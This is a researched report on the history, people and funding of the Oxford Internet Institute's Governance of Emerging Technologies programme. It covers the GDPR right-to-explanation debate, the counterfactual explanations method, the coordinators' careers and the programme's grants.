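# History, people and funding of the Oxford Internet Institute's Governance of Emerging Technologies programme

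## How the programme formed, 2016 to 2019

The Governance of Emerging Technologies programme (GET) is a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department founded in 2001 that studies the social effects of digital technology. Three people coordinate it: the lawyer Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the machine-learning researcher Chris Russell. According to the group's web page, *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, they study what the law requires of new technologies, what is ethically desirable and what is technically feasible. The work began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in force since May 2018, and its rules on automated decisions. Software makes these decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, with little or no human involvement.

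### The claimed right to explanation

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it took effect. Over the following months, researchers, journalists and public bodies said that it would entitle people to an explanation of any decision an algorithm made about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, for example, wrote in 2016 that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no such right. They dated their draft 28 December 2016 and posted it online four weeks later. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, was then at the OII.

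They began by separating two meanings of "explanation". One is an account of the system in general, such as what kinds of data a credit-scoring program uses and what its scores are for. The other is an account of a single decision, such as why an applicant got a particular score and how much each fact counted. Before a decision, only the general account is possible. The public discussion concerned explanations of single decisions, given afterwards, and the researchers looked for a right to such explanations in three places.

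Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. In those two cases the company must offer safeguards that let the person state a view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, which lists nearly the same safeguards as Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered preamble to an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 1989 that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule.

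The drafting history supported the same conclusion. The European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed moving it to the recital, where it ended up. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had deliberately omitted the right.

Articles 13 and 14 looked more promising, because they require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of those decisions. But because companies owe this information when they collect the data, or within about a month if the data come from a third party, the paper concluded that it could only cover how the system works in general.

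Article 15, the right of access, was the hard case for the paper's argument because people can invoke it at any time, including after a decision, though it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14. The paper relied on wording and precedent. "Envisaged consequences" is forward-looking, and the German text refers to intended effects. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had contained a similar right of access, and national authorities had mostly let companies answer with a general description, while protecting their trade secrets. On this reading, the GDPR created only a limited "right to be informed". The paper called it "plausible (but unlikely)" that a court would some day find a fuller right in Article 15.

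Even then a gap would remain, because these protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could have an employee sign off whatever the software recommends, and on a strict reading the decision would no longer count as solely automated. The Parliament had proposed "solely or predominantly", but the final text kept only "solely". German judges had already adopted the strict reading under the old law, in litigation over the credit agency SCHUFA, reasoning that the software had merely prepared the evidence and a human had decided. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave favoured a looser reading, under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved does not actively assess the software's result. Wachter and colleagues thought the question open. They argued that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and proposed changes to strengthen it, although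 their paper's title could be mistaken for a defence of companies that keep their methods secret.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in the same journal that November with *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They agreed that no provision is labelled a "right to explanation". But Articles 13 to 15 give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, and in their view that is a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". They wanted judges to interpret it functionally, so that the information at least enables people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law.

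A general description is enough if Article 15 exists to let people know that a system is in use and roughly what it does. But it is of little use if the article exists to let them contest a decision, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Wachter and colleagues had anticipated this argument and listed it among the ways a court might yet establish the right, though they attached it to Article 22, not Article 15.

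### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it cited trade secrecy. It sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her on credit grounds. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15, and a court in Vienna, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose to her.

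The judges ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 affords "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. They reasoned that the main purpose of the information, when a decision is automated, is to let people state their view and contest the outcome, and that people cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons. They also cited Recital 71. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

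Selbst and Powles had the stronger argument on the central question, and the right was established in the way that Wachter and colleagues had thought unlikely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an overview from October 2026, likewise describes the EU's right as now having content. The right is still limited to solely automated decisions, however, since the ruling concerns decisions within Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows that gap somewhat by giving people a separate right to an explanation when someone makes a significant decision about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated.

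The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the court excluded in-depth technical information and set up a burdensome procedure for trade secrets.

The GDPR may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 22 October 2026).

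### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, with a binding right to explanation looking doubtful, Wachter and Mittelstadt turned to what a useful explanation would look like, and Russell joined them. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, came out that November and was the first by all three of GET's later coordinators. All three listed the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as an affiliation. Wachter and Mittelstadt also listed the OII, and Russell the University of Surrey.

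A black box is a system whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow. Opening one for a layperson is hard, since a modern neural network may have millions of interacting parameters, and companies have reasons to keep their methods to themselves. The authors' answer was to leave the box shut and tell the person what would have changed the outcome. Their example is a refused loan:

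> "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000."

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced a different decision, for example that a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Such explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time.

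To find such a statement, a computer searches for an input that is close to the person's own but yields the wanted output. The paper puts this as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual data, $x'$ is the altered data, $f_w$ is the model with its trained weights $w$, and $y'$ is the desired output. The first term, the error, measures how far the model's output for the altered data is from the desired output. The second term, $d(x, x')$, is the distance between the altered data and the actual data. $\lambda$ sets how much the error counts relative to the distance.

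1. Keep the model's weights fixed. Training a model means adjusting the weights to fit the data; here the data move and the weights stay put.
2. Choose the wanted output $y'$, for instance the score at which the lender approves.
3. Start with random values for $x'$, and let a standard optimisation program adjust them until the whole sum is as small as it can make it.
4. Compare the model's output with $y'$. If it is still too far off, raise $\lambda$, which makes the error more costly, and repeat the search.
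5. Run the procedure again from other starting points and keep the best answer. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

If a model behaved like the one in the loan example, $x$ would contain the income of £30,000 and everything else the lender knows, and the search would return an $x'$ with only the income changed, to £45,000.

The choice of $d$ matters a great deal, as one of the paper's tests shows. The authors trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. A predicted score of 0 meant an average student. The authors asked what would have raised one student's predicted score from −0.19 to 0.

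| | Race (coded 0 or 1) | Exam score | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's actual data | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Counterfactual with ordinary (Euclidean) distance | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| The same, with race forced to be 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Counterfactual with distances scaled to each variable's spread | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

The first attempt gave the student a race of −0.65, which is meaningless. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but the search still tended to change the grade average, because grades vary over a smaller range of numbers than exam scores do. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread, produced a sensible answer that changed only the exam score, from 30.5 to 33.0. The model was the same throughout, so whoever chooses the distance measure partly determines which reason the person is given.

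A second test, on diabetes risk, measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences, which favours changing few variables. This gave short statements about one or two measurements, such as the insulin level at which a particular person's risk score would be about one half.

The authors acknowledged two limits. First, the method has no causal model, so it treats variables as independent, although in practice changing one often changes others. They replied that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their data without one. Second, a counterfactual may rest on a correct fact that the person cannot change, so they proposed offering several counterfactuals.

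The idea had precedents. The 2017 paper cited earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who had looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". It also noted that researchers who try to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture solve nearly the same problem. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which adapted the method to generative AI, credits both Martens and Provost and the 2017 paper.

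The proposal also addressed the legal gap. Wachter and colleagues urged companies to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, with or without human involvement, and however small the effect. Companies could do this without disclosing how their models work internally.

In January 2019 the three returned to the subject at a computer science conference with *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019). The paper criticised the more common approach of building a simple model that imitates the complex one near a given decision. They compared such models to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well as long as they know where it stops being accurate. Laypeople given a simplified model usually don't know its limits and may be misled. Research in philosophy and psychology suggested to them that people who ask "why?" mostly want to know why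 one outcome happened rather than another, which counterfactuals show.

### Uptake and criticism

Most of what is known about the early influence of this work comes from the University of Oxford itself. *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* is a case study that the university submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic assessment of university research. Universities use these case studies to present evidence of their own impact, so they have a strong incentive to describe it favourably.

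Its best-supported claim concerns the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators that issued guidance on the law. In the 2018 version of its guidelines on automated decisions, the Working Party wrote that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", which addresses the gap the first paper described. According to the case study, the guidelines list both 2017 papers as recommended reading. The university also says that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew heavily on counterfactual explanations in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

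On Google, the case study cites the What-If Tool, software released in September 2018 that lets developers examine a model's behaviour, and a company white paper of January 2019 that refers to the counterfactuals paper. The case study also reports that Google acknowledged the research as the basis for the tool. Readers can check these sources, but the claim that counterfactuals were "the only practical means" of making such decisions understandable is closer to advertising.

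The university says that members of the House of Lords proposed amendments for a right to explanation after Wachter testified to a Lords committee on 31 October 2017. However, the list of amendments it cites is dated 24 October, so they did not result from the testimony. The paper, which had been public since January, may still have influenced them. Parliament did not adopt the amendments.

In 2025 the CJEU came close to the counterfactual idea when it suggested that a company might satisfy Article 15 by telling people how far a change in their data "would have led to a different result". The judges relied on the Working Party's guidelines but did not cite the Oxford papers, so any influence the papers had was at most indirect.

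Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations, including counterfactuals, often fail to give people knowledge they can act on. In one example, a rejected borrower learns that the bank would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. The borrower cannot become younger, but could use advice to cancel some credit cards. The three authors had conceded this much in 2017, and offering several counterfactuals does help. It is harder to answer Górski's further point that people in this position also need a legal justification, a reason why the lender was entitled to decide as it did. A counterfactual can show that age changed the outcome, and so give someone grounds to complain, but it cannot show that the lender was allowed to consider age.

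### The launch

The OII announced GET on 16 December 2019. The programme largely combined work that was already under way, and the OII's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019) names the four projects that GET brought together.

"Explaining Black-Box Decisions" continued the work on counterfactuals. The Oxford Internet Institute described the 2017 method as a proof of concept, which the project would turn into a practical tool for people subject to automated decisions. Two more projects, "AI and the Right to Reasonable Algorithmic Inferences" and "A Right to Reasonable Inferences in Advertising and Financial Services", were named after a right that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed, the right to have high-risk inferences about oneself justified and to challenge them. The remaining project was "Ethical Auditing for Automated Decision-Making".

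The announcement set out three themes. "Accountability and explainability" covered the same questions as the two 2017 papers. "Data and inferences" was about privacy when companies can derive new facts about people from the data they hold. "Bias and fairness" was about finding and reducing discrimination by algorithms.

When the OII announced the programme in December 2019, it expected the programme to run until 2022. The programme page now lists its dates as January 2019 to December 2024.

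## Members and their place within Oxford

Wachter came to GET from law, Mittelstadt from medical ethics and Russell from computer vision. All three have posts at the OII, though Wachter now also heads a department in Potsdam and Mittelstadt leads a project in Berlin.

### Sandra Wachter

Wachter completed a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna in 2016 and then moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Sandra Wachter*. Before joining the OII, she also studied at Oxford and worked for the Austrian Ministry of Health and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Her work at the academy covered connectivity, AI and autonomous systems, according to STM's early biography, *Sandra Wachter*.

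Wachter joined the OII as a postdoctoral researcher in February 2017, according to her CV, which the European Molecular Biology Laboratory has posted under the title *Sandra Wachter*. She was therefore not yet on the staff when she, Mittelstadt and Floridi finished their draft on the right to explanation in late December 2016. She became a research fellow in 2018, an associate professor in April 2019, eight months before the OII announced GET, and Professor of Technology and Regulation in August 2022.

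In March 2025 Wachter took over a new department, also named "Technology and Regulation", at the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI), which runs a joint engineering faculty with the University of Potsdam. She holds a Humboldt Professorship there, a German research award. She kept her Oxford chair, which HPI mentions in its announcement, *Two new professors for the HPI*. In June 2026 the OII still listed her under her old title in *Professor Sandra Wachter*. She is also building a group in Potsdam. HPI advertised a three-year position under her, *Postdoctoral Researcher (m/f/x) in Technology and Regulation*, and expected the successful candidate to move to Germany.

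### Brent Mittelstadt

Mittelstadt wrote his doctoral thesis at De Montfort University in Leicester, on devices that monitor people's health outside hospital. He interviewed potential users in England and examined how treating patients at a distance might affect medicine as a moral practice. The university's old staff profile, *Dr Brent Mittelstadt*, lists him under its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility.

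At Oxford, Mittelstadt worked with Floridi on the ethics of biomedical "big data", and the two edited a book on it in 2016. According to Convoco's biography from that period, *Dr Brent Mittelstadt*, he also organised the OII's research cluster on the ethics and philosophy of information, which Wachter later joined. Mittelstadt and Wachter co-wrote a survey of the ethics of algorithms with three others in 2016, about three years before the programme began.

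The fullest chronology of Brent Mittelstadt's Oxford career comes from a booking agency, which is a weak source. AI Speakers Agency's *Brent Mittelstadt* dates his arrival to 2014, his associate professorship and appointment as the OII's Director of Research to 2022, and his current post as Professor of Data Ethics and Policy to 2024.

Oxford's own pages disagree about whether he is still Director of Research:

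| Date | Source | Title |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OII staff listing | Director of Research, Associate Professor, Senior Research Fellow |
| March 2026 | OII profile | Professor of Data Ethics and Policy, and Director of Research |
| June 2026 | OII staff listing | Professor of Data Ethics and Policy |
| June 2026 | University's expert directory | Professor of Data Ethics and Policy, and Director of Research |
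| October 2026 | University's introduction to an opinion article | Professor of Data Ethics and Policy |

Mittelstadt has most likely stepped down as director. The OII removed the title from its staff listing, *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, some time after the May 2024 version. His longer OII profile and the University of Oxford's directory entry, *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, still include the title, but a deliberate removal is better evidence than text that may not have been updated. The longer profile seems out of date, since it lists him as currently co-leading a project that the OII announced in 2019, and the directory entry may be too. The October article, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, lists him only as a professor, and the booking agency calls him a former director.

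The timing also fits, since leadership roles at the OII typically last three years (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) and a term that began in 2022 would have ended around 2025. Some terms run longer, though. Andrew Przybylski, an earlier Director of Research, recalled in the Huo Family Foundation's *In Conversation With…Andrew Przybylski* that he had done the job for about five years.

In Berlin, Mittelstadt is co-principal investigator of a Weizenbaum Institute research group on how norms are set and decisions made. He leads its project on the ethics and governance of innovation, which runs from 2025 to 2030 with the OII and HPI as partners. The institute's page *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* still lists the OII as his home organisation.

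### Chris Russell

Russell works on computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. He was a Reader, a senior academic rank, at the University of Surrey and led a group on safe and ethical AI at the Turing Institute. His work outside GET includes mapping for self-driving cars and forecasts of Arctic melting, according to his profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy*. He also devised one of the first methods for applying causal reasoning to algorithmic fairness.

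He became a research affiliate of the OII in 2019 and joined its staff on 1 September 2023 as Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy, a post that carries a fellowship at Exeter College. One of GET's three coordinators therefore worked elsewhere for more than four of the six years in the programme's official dates.

For part of that time he worked for Amazon. He joined Oxford from Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, according to *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (2023), a notice published under his own name. He was a senior scientist there in February 2023, when he gave a lecture in Lausanne (EPFL's *Talk of Chris Russell (AWS)*). It is less clear when he started. Amazon Science's undated article *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability* describes him as "now an Amazon senior applied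 scientist" and Wachter as an associate professor, a rank she held until August 2022, so he had probably joined by then. He was still active in GET while at Amazon or shortly before. In the acknowledgements of *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), he describes himself as a member and thanks his colleagues in the programme.

The dates matter because the article is about Amazon's use of the group's work. Amazon had built the three coordinators' measure, conditional demographic disparity (CDD), into a product that checks AI systems for bias. CDD measures whether a group is over-represented among those rejected when similar cases are compared. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on the product, told Amazon Science that he found the paper while reviewing the literature. Russell was at the Turing Institute when the three wrote it, so there is no reason to think that he wrote it for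 Amazon. It is unclear whether he joined the company before or after Das found the paper. The Oxford Internet Institute cites the adoption as evidence of GET's impact without mentioning that Russell, who helped devise the measure, went to work for Amazon. The adoption is still evidence that developers found the measure useful, but Amazon was not a wholly independent judge.

### How the three work together

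The coordinators describe a collaboration that reflects their training. In the University of Oxford's *Applying philosophy to AI*, Mittelstadt says that when he reaches a question that a philosopher lacks the tools to answer, such as whether an AI system is telling the truth, he takes it to colleagues in law, psychology or computer science. Wachter told Amazon Science that the work on CDD began with the legal notion of fairness, and that the group then looked for an equivalent among the measures computer scientists already used. Russell supplies much of the technical side. He is the last-named author, usually the senior researcher in computer science, on the paper that introduced OxonFair, the group's software for making algorithms fairer.

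Biographies of the three differ on who is in charge. Oxford's directory says Mittelstadt founded GET, the EPFL notice calls Russell a cofounder, and Wachter's CV says she leads it. People usually write or approve their own biographies, so these are weak evidence of rank. The OII and the University of Oxford's *Towards better governance of emerging technologies* name all three as coordinators.

### The wider group

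GET's other members are harder to identify. In June 2025 the Oxford Internet Institute described the coordinators as working "with the support of" Silvia Milano, Netta Weinstein and Johann Laux. By May 2026 it had removed those names. Other researchers have written papers with the coordinators, but that alone does not make them members, because researchers often write papers with people from other departments and universities.

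The table draws on the publication list in Mittelstadt's Weizenbaum profile.

| Researcher | Subject of the joint papers | Dates | Link to GET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvia Milano | Online targeting | 2021 | Supported the coordinators |
| Johann Laux | Online advertising, audits of platforms, the EU's AI Act | 2021–2024 | Supported the coordinators |
| Netta Weinstein | What motivates developers of medical AI; why people comply with the law | 2023–2025 | Supported the coordinators |
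| Alice Liefgreen | Fairness and transparency among developers of medical AI | 2023–2025 | Co-author |
| Daria Onitiu | Medical device law, language models in medicine | 2024–2025 | Co-author |
| Eoin Delaney | The OxonFair software | 2024 | Co-author |
| Will Hawkins | Ethics of paying people to prepare AI data, toxic output, deepfakes | 2023–2025 | Co-author |

Laux wrote the most with the coordinators, including several papers on the EU's rules for online platforms and AI. Weinstein's papers with them drew on psychology, which GET doesn't usually list alongside law, ethics and computer science when it describes itself. These papers relate to Trustworthiness Auditing for AI, a project that Mittelstadt led jointly with the University of Reading and that included psychologists' methods from the start. Kai, a former researcher on that project, is also linked to GET in his OII staff profile.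 He worked on making machine-learning models more transparent.

### A programme inside a department

GET is a programme within the OII, not an institute itself. The OII is a full department with its own students and director. Scott Hale has been its director since January 2026. GET's coordinators hold OII job titles, none of which includes GET's name.

The OII runs other programmes alongside Governance of Emerging Technologies, and the same people can belong to several. Russell's named post, for instance, comes under the OII's programme on AI, government and policy, which supports staff and doctoral students who study how governments should respond to AI. That programme also partners with the Technical University of Munich's campus in Heilbronn.

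GET's connection with Oxford's Law Faculty runs mainly through Wachter. She is affiliated with the faculty and its Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, and also with the Oxford Martin School, another research body in the university. These personal affiliations do not make GET a joint programme with the faculty.

GET is separate from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, though outsiders could confuse the two because both work on the ethics of AI and Wachter gave a seminar at the institute in November 2026. The institute has its own research staff and a director, the philosopher Edward Harcourt, whom the university interviewed in *Professor Edward Harcourt*. Its links with the OII do not depend on GET. Ekaterina Hertog, who studies how digital technology changes private life, holds a post at both the institute and the OII, according to the OII's *Lockdown lessons on balance and belonging at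 work*. The OII moved into the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities in September 2025, and the institute held Wachter's seminar in the same building.

### Whether GET is still running

The three coordinators still work together, but GET may no longer exist as a formal programme. Its official end date was December 2024, and the OII has not announced an extension on the programme's page.

The most recent evidence that GET continues is weaker than it looks, because it repeats older wording. In its notice for Wachter's seminar of 25 November 2026, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies*, the Institute for Ethics in AI says she "leads and coordinates" GET. The same phrase appears in the CV that EMBL posted, which predates her move to Potsdam, so the institute probably reused an old biography. The OII's June 2026 staff listing describes Mittelstadt as GET's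 "founder/coordinator" in a sentence unchanged since May 2024.

Between June 2025 and May 2026, somebody at the OII edited the programme's own page, removing the three supporting researchers and changing Russell's title from "Dr." to "Prof.". The editor kept the December 2024 end date, but also kept the statements that the programme has three coordinators and that they are looking for new collaborators. The editor evidently did not think GET was defunct, more than six months after it had officially ended.

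An outside partner also treats GET as active. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Ethics and Governance of Innovation*, which describes Mittelstadt's Berlin project, says the project "works closely with" the GET research group. The project began in 2025, after GET had officially ended, so the description cannot be left over from before then. However, Mittelstadt leads the project and may have written the description himself.

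The collaboration is better documented than the programme. In July 2025 Russell shared two job adverts on Bluesky. One was for a postdoctoral researcher at the OII to work with him and Mittelstadt from that October. The other was for a position with Wachter in Potsdam, collaborating with Russell and Mittelstadt in Oxford. Mittelstadt and Wachter were still writing together in October 2026, when the university published their article on what the public should demand from AI companies. The article described both as professors at the OII.

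## Who funded the research

Funders paid for GET's work one project at a time, and the programme's official dates follow those of its grants. It officially began in January 2019, the month Wachter's fellowship project started. The OII first expected GET to end in 2022, and two of the grants behind its founding projects ran out that June. The current end date is December 2024, when a later project on trustworthy AI also finished, so it probably marks the end of a grant rather than a decision to close the programme.

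The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, awarded two fellowships. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, contributed through the Alan Turing Institute. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, and a fund held by the Miami Foundation supported a project on the right to reasonable inferences. The project on trustworthy AI was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity; the Sloan Foundation, an American science funder; and NHSx, a government unit for digital technology in England's health service. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, paid for a project before the programme was called GET.

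In the table, a dash marks a detail that the OII does not give when it describes the funding.

| Funder | Project | Lead | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe | — | January 2018 – January 2019 | — |
| British Academy | Ethical Auditing for Automated Decision-Making | Mittelstadt | January 2018 – June 2021 | — |
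| British Academy | AI and the Right to Reasonable Algorithmic Inferences | Wachter | January 2019 – June 2022 | — |
| EPSRC, through the Turing Institute | A Right to Reasonable Inferences in Advertising and Financial Services; probably also Explaining Black-Box Decisions | — | — | — |
| Miami Foundation, for other donors | A Right to Reasonable Inferences in Advertising and Financial Services | Wachter and Mittelstadt | July 2019 – June 2022 | $365,000 |
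| Luminate | A Right to Reasonable Inferences in Advertising and Financial Services | Wachter and Mittelstadt | July 2019 – June 2022 | Possibly $500,000 |
| Sloan Foundation | Trustworthiness Auditing for AI | Mittelstadt | September 2021 – December 2024 | $599,153 |
| Wellcome Trust | Trustworthiness Auditing for AI | Mittelstadt | September 2021 – December 2024 | — |
| NHSx | Trustworthiness Auditing for AI | Mittelstadt | September 2021 – December 2024 | — |

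The two confirmed amounts total $964,153, which leaves out most of the grants. Another OII group, the Programme on Democracy and Technology, discloses more about its funding. Its *Funding Partners* lists the recipient, dates and amount for most of its grants, and includes a $210,000 donation from Microsoft.

### Fellowships and research council money

Mittelstadt won a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in 2017 and Wachter won one in 2018, according to the Academy's *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2017* and *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2018*. The project dates come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Ethical auditing for automated decision-making* and *AI and the Right to Reasonable Algorithmic Inferences*. The institute has published two grant numbers, PF170151 and PF2180114, without matching them to people. The numbers seem to contain the award years, so the first is almost certainly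 Mittelstadt's and the second Wachter's.

Mittelstadt proposed to set requirements for auditing automated decisions, starting by classifying the harms they can cause. Wachter argued in her proposal that work on explainable AI had "reached a deadlock" because researchers wrongly assumed that people already had a right to reasonable decisions from AI. She planned to propose such a right.

The grant numbers appear in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Consumers missing out on products and offers through tech giants unfair profiling* (2021), a press release about a paper on online advertising. The paper came out of the project on inferences in advertising and finance, and the release lists that project's funding sources as Luminate, the Miami Foundation, both fellowships, and "the EPSRC via the Alan Turing Institute". The OII's description of the project lists only Luminate and the Miami Foundation.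 The fellowships probably paid for Mittelstadt's and Wachter's time, so the grants were less separate than the table suggests.

In its 2019 launch notice, the Oxford Internet Institute listed EPSRC and the Turing Institute as two of GET's five funders, but judging by the wording about EPSRC, they seem to have been a single source of money. That money probably paid for Explaining Black-Box Decisions, since the British Academy, Luminate and the Miami Foundation funded the other three founding projects. The grant number, EP/N510129/1, does not show how much of the grant reached the group.

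### The Miami Foundation and Luminate

The Miami Foundation was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds and pays out other donors' money. The money belonged to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a research effort and grant-making fund that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center launched in 2017. Its donors were the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

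Hoffman and Luminate, which grew out of the Omidyar Network, each gave the Initiative $10 million, Knight gave $5 million and Hewlett gave $1 million, according to an evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth for the research firm Caribou Digital. Between 2017 and 2022 the Initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, including $365,000 (about 1.6%) to the OII to develop GET. The evaluators worked for the Miami Foundation and relied heavily on what grantees told them, so their judgments of impact are less reliable than the grant amount, for which they also had the grantees' financial documents.

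The OII probably got the grant through personal contacts. The Initiative's organisers wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and a fairly informal selection process. They gave most of the money to the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, and held one open competition, in 2019, for projects on AI and the news. The remaining 29 awards, worth about $8.1 million, were "network grants", for which the Initiative's director, Tim Hwang, and the two American centres sought recipients among people they knew. GET's grant fits only this group. Funders often give money this way in a new field, but it means the OII did not have to compete in an open call.

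Luminate also directly supported the Oxford Internet Institute's project *A Right to Reasonable Inferences in Advertising and Financial Services*. The OII's description of the project names the Miami Foundation and Luminate as if they were unconnected, but Luminate had supplied 38% of the money the Miami Foundation was paying out. If every grant drew on the donors in proportion to their contributions, about $140,000 of the OII's $365,000 came from Luminate. The project's two named funders were therefore not fully independent of each other. Oxford's lists of GET's funders omit Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett, although the university's REF case study does specify the Miami Foundation's "AI Fund".

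The amount Luminate gave directly is uncertain. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Oxford Internet Institute*, lists Luminate grants to the OII of $999,127 in 2018 and $500,000 in 2019, but gives no purpose for either. The 2018 grant almost certainly went to research on online propaganda. The Programme on Democracy and Technology reports a Luminate gift of $1,030,627 that began in June 2018, and Luminate lists a grant to Oxford for that programme under its former name, the Computational Propaganda Programme.

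The propaganda researchers report no funding from Luminate in 2019, so the $500,000 probably went to someone else at the OII. GET is the most likely recipient, because its Luminate-funded project on inferences started that July. If so, the project received $865,000 from the two funders. But this conclusion relies on elimination, and the directory contains mistakes, such as giving the OII's founding year as 2019 instead of 2001.

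### Trustworthiness Auditing for AI

The largest confirmed grant is the $599,153 that the Sloan Foundation (2021) awarded to Oxford, with Mittelstadt as the investigator. Sloan made the grant under the "Trust in AI" initiative and wanted research that drew on philosophy, sociology, psychology, computer science and law. That helps explain the psychologists among GET's collaborators.

The researchers planned to test how well existing toolkits for AI accountability work in different settings, then assemble a "meta-toolkit" of methods, standards and guidelines. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Trustworthiness Auditing for AI* lists Wellcome and NHSx as the other funders but gives no amounts for them. According to the University of Oxford's later profile of GET, the NHSx money came from the Department of Health and Social Care.

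The project was based on the view that people must be able to trust AI systems before society can benefit from their widespread adoption. A health department that hopes to use AI has its own reasons to favour that view, so this funder, like the companies, had a stake in the subject.

### DeepMind and company money

DeepMind funded a project on whether software could explain automated decisions to people, and which codes of practice might prevent biased or harmful outcomes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe* gives the project's funder and dates, but not its lead or the amount and terms of the funding. In its REF case study, the University of Oxford lists DeepMind among the funders of Wachter's research.

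The 2019 launch notice does not mention DeepMind because the OII was listing the programme's current funders, and DeepMind's project had ended eleven months earlier. That project was not one of the four that formed GET.

The omission from Oxford's later profile is harder to justify. In it, the university credits the GET team with counterfactual explanations, which date from 2017, and says that Google has acknowledged the work, but the list of funders leaves out DeepMind. If GET takes credit for work done before its launch, its list of funders should cover the same years. The university had, however, already disclosed the funding in the case study.

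DeepMind's funding is unlikely to have influenced the conclusions of the group's best-known early papers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had finished a draft of their paper on the right to explanation by the end of 2016. The counterfactuals paper was published in November 2017, two months before DeepMind's project began, although talks about the grant may have started earlier. *Explaining Explanations in AI* appeared in the project's final month and is on the same subject, so DeepMind's money may well have supported it.

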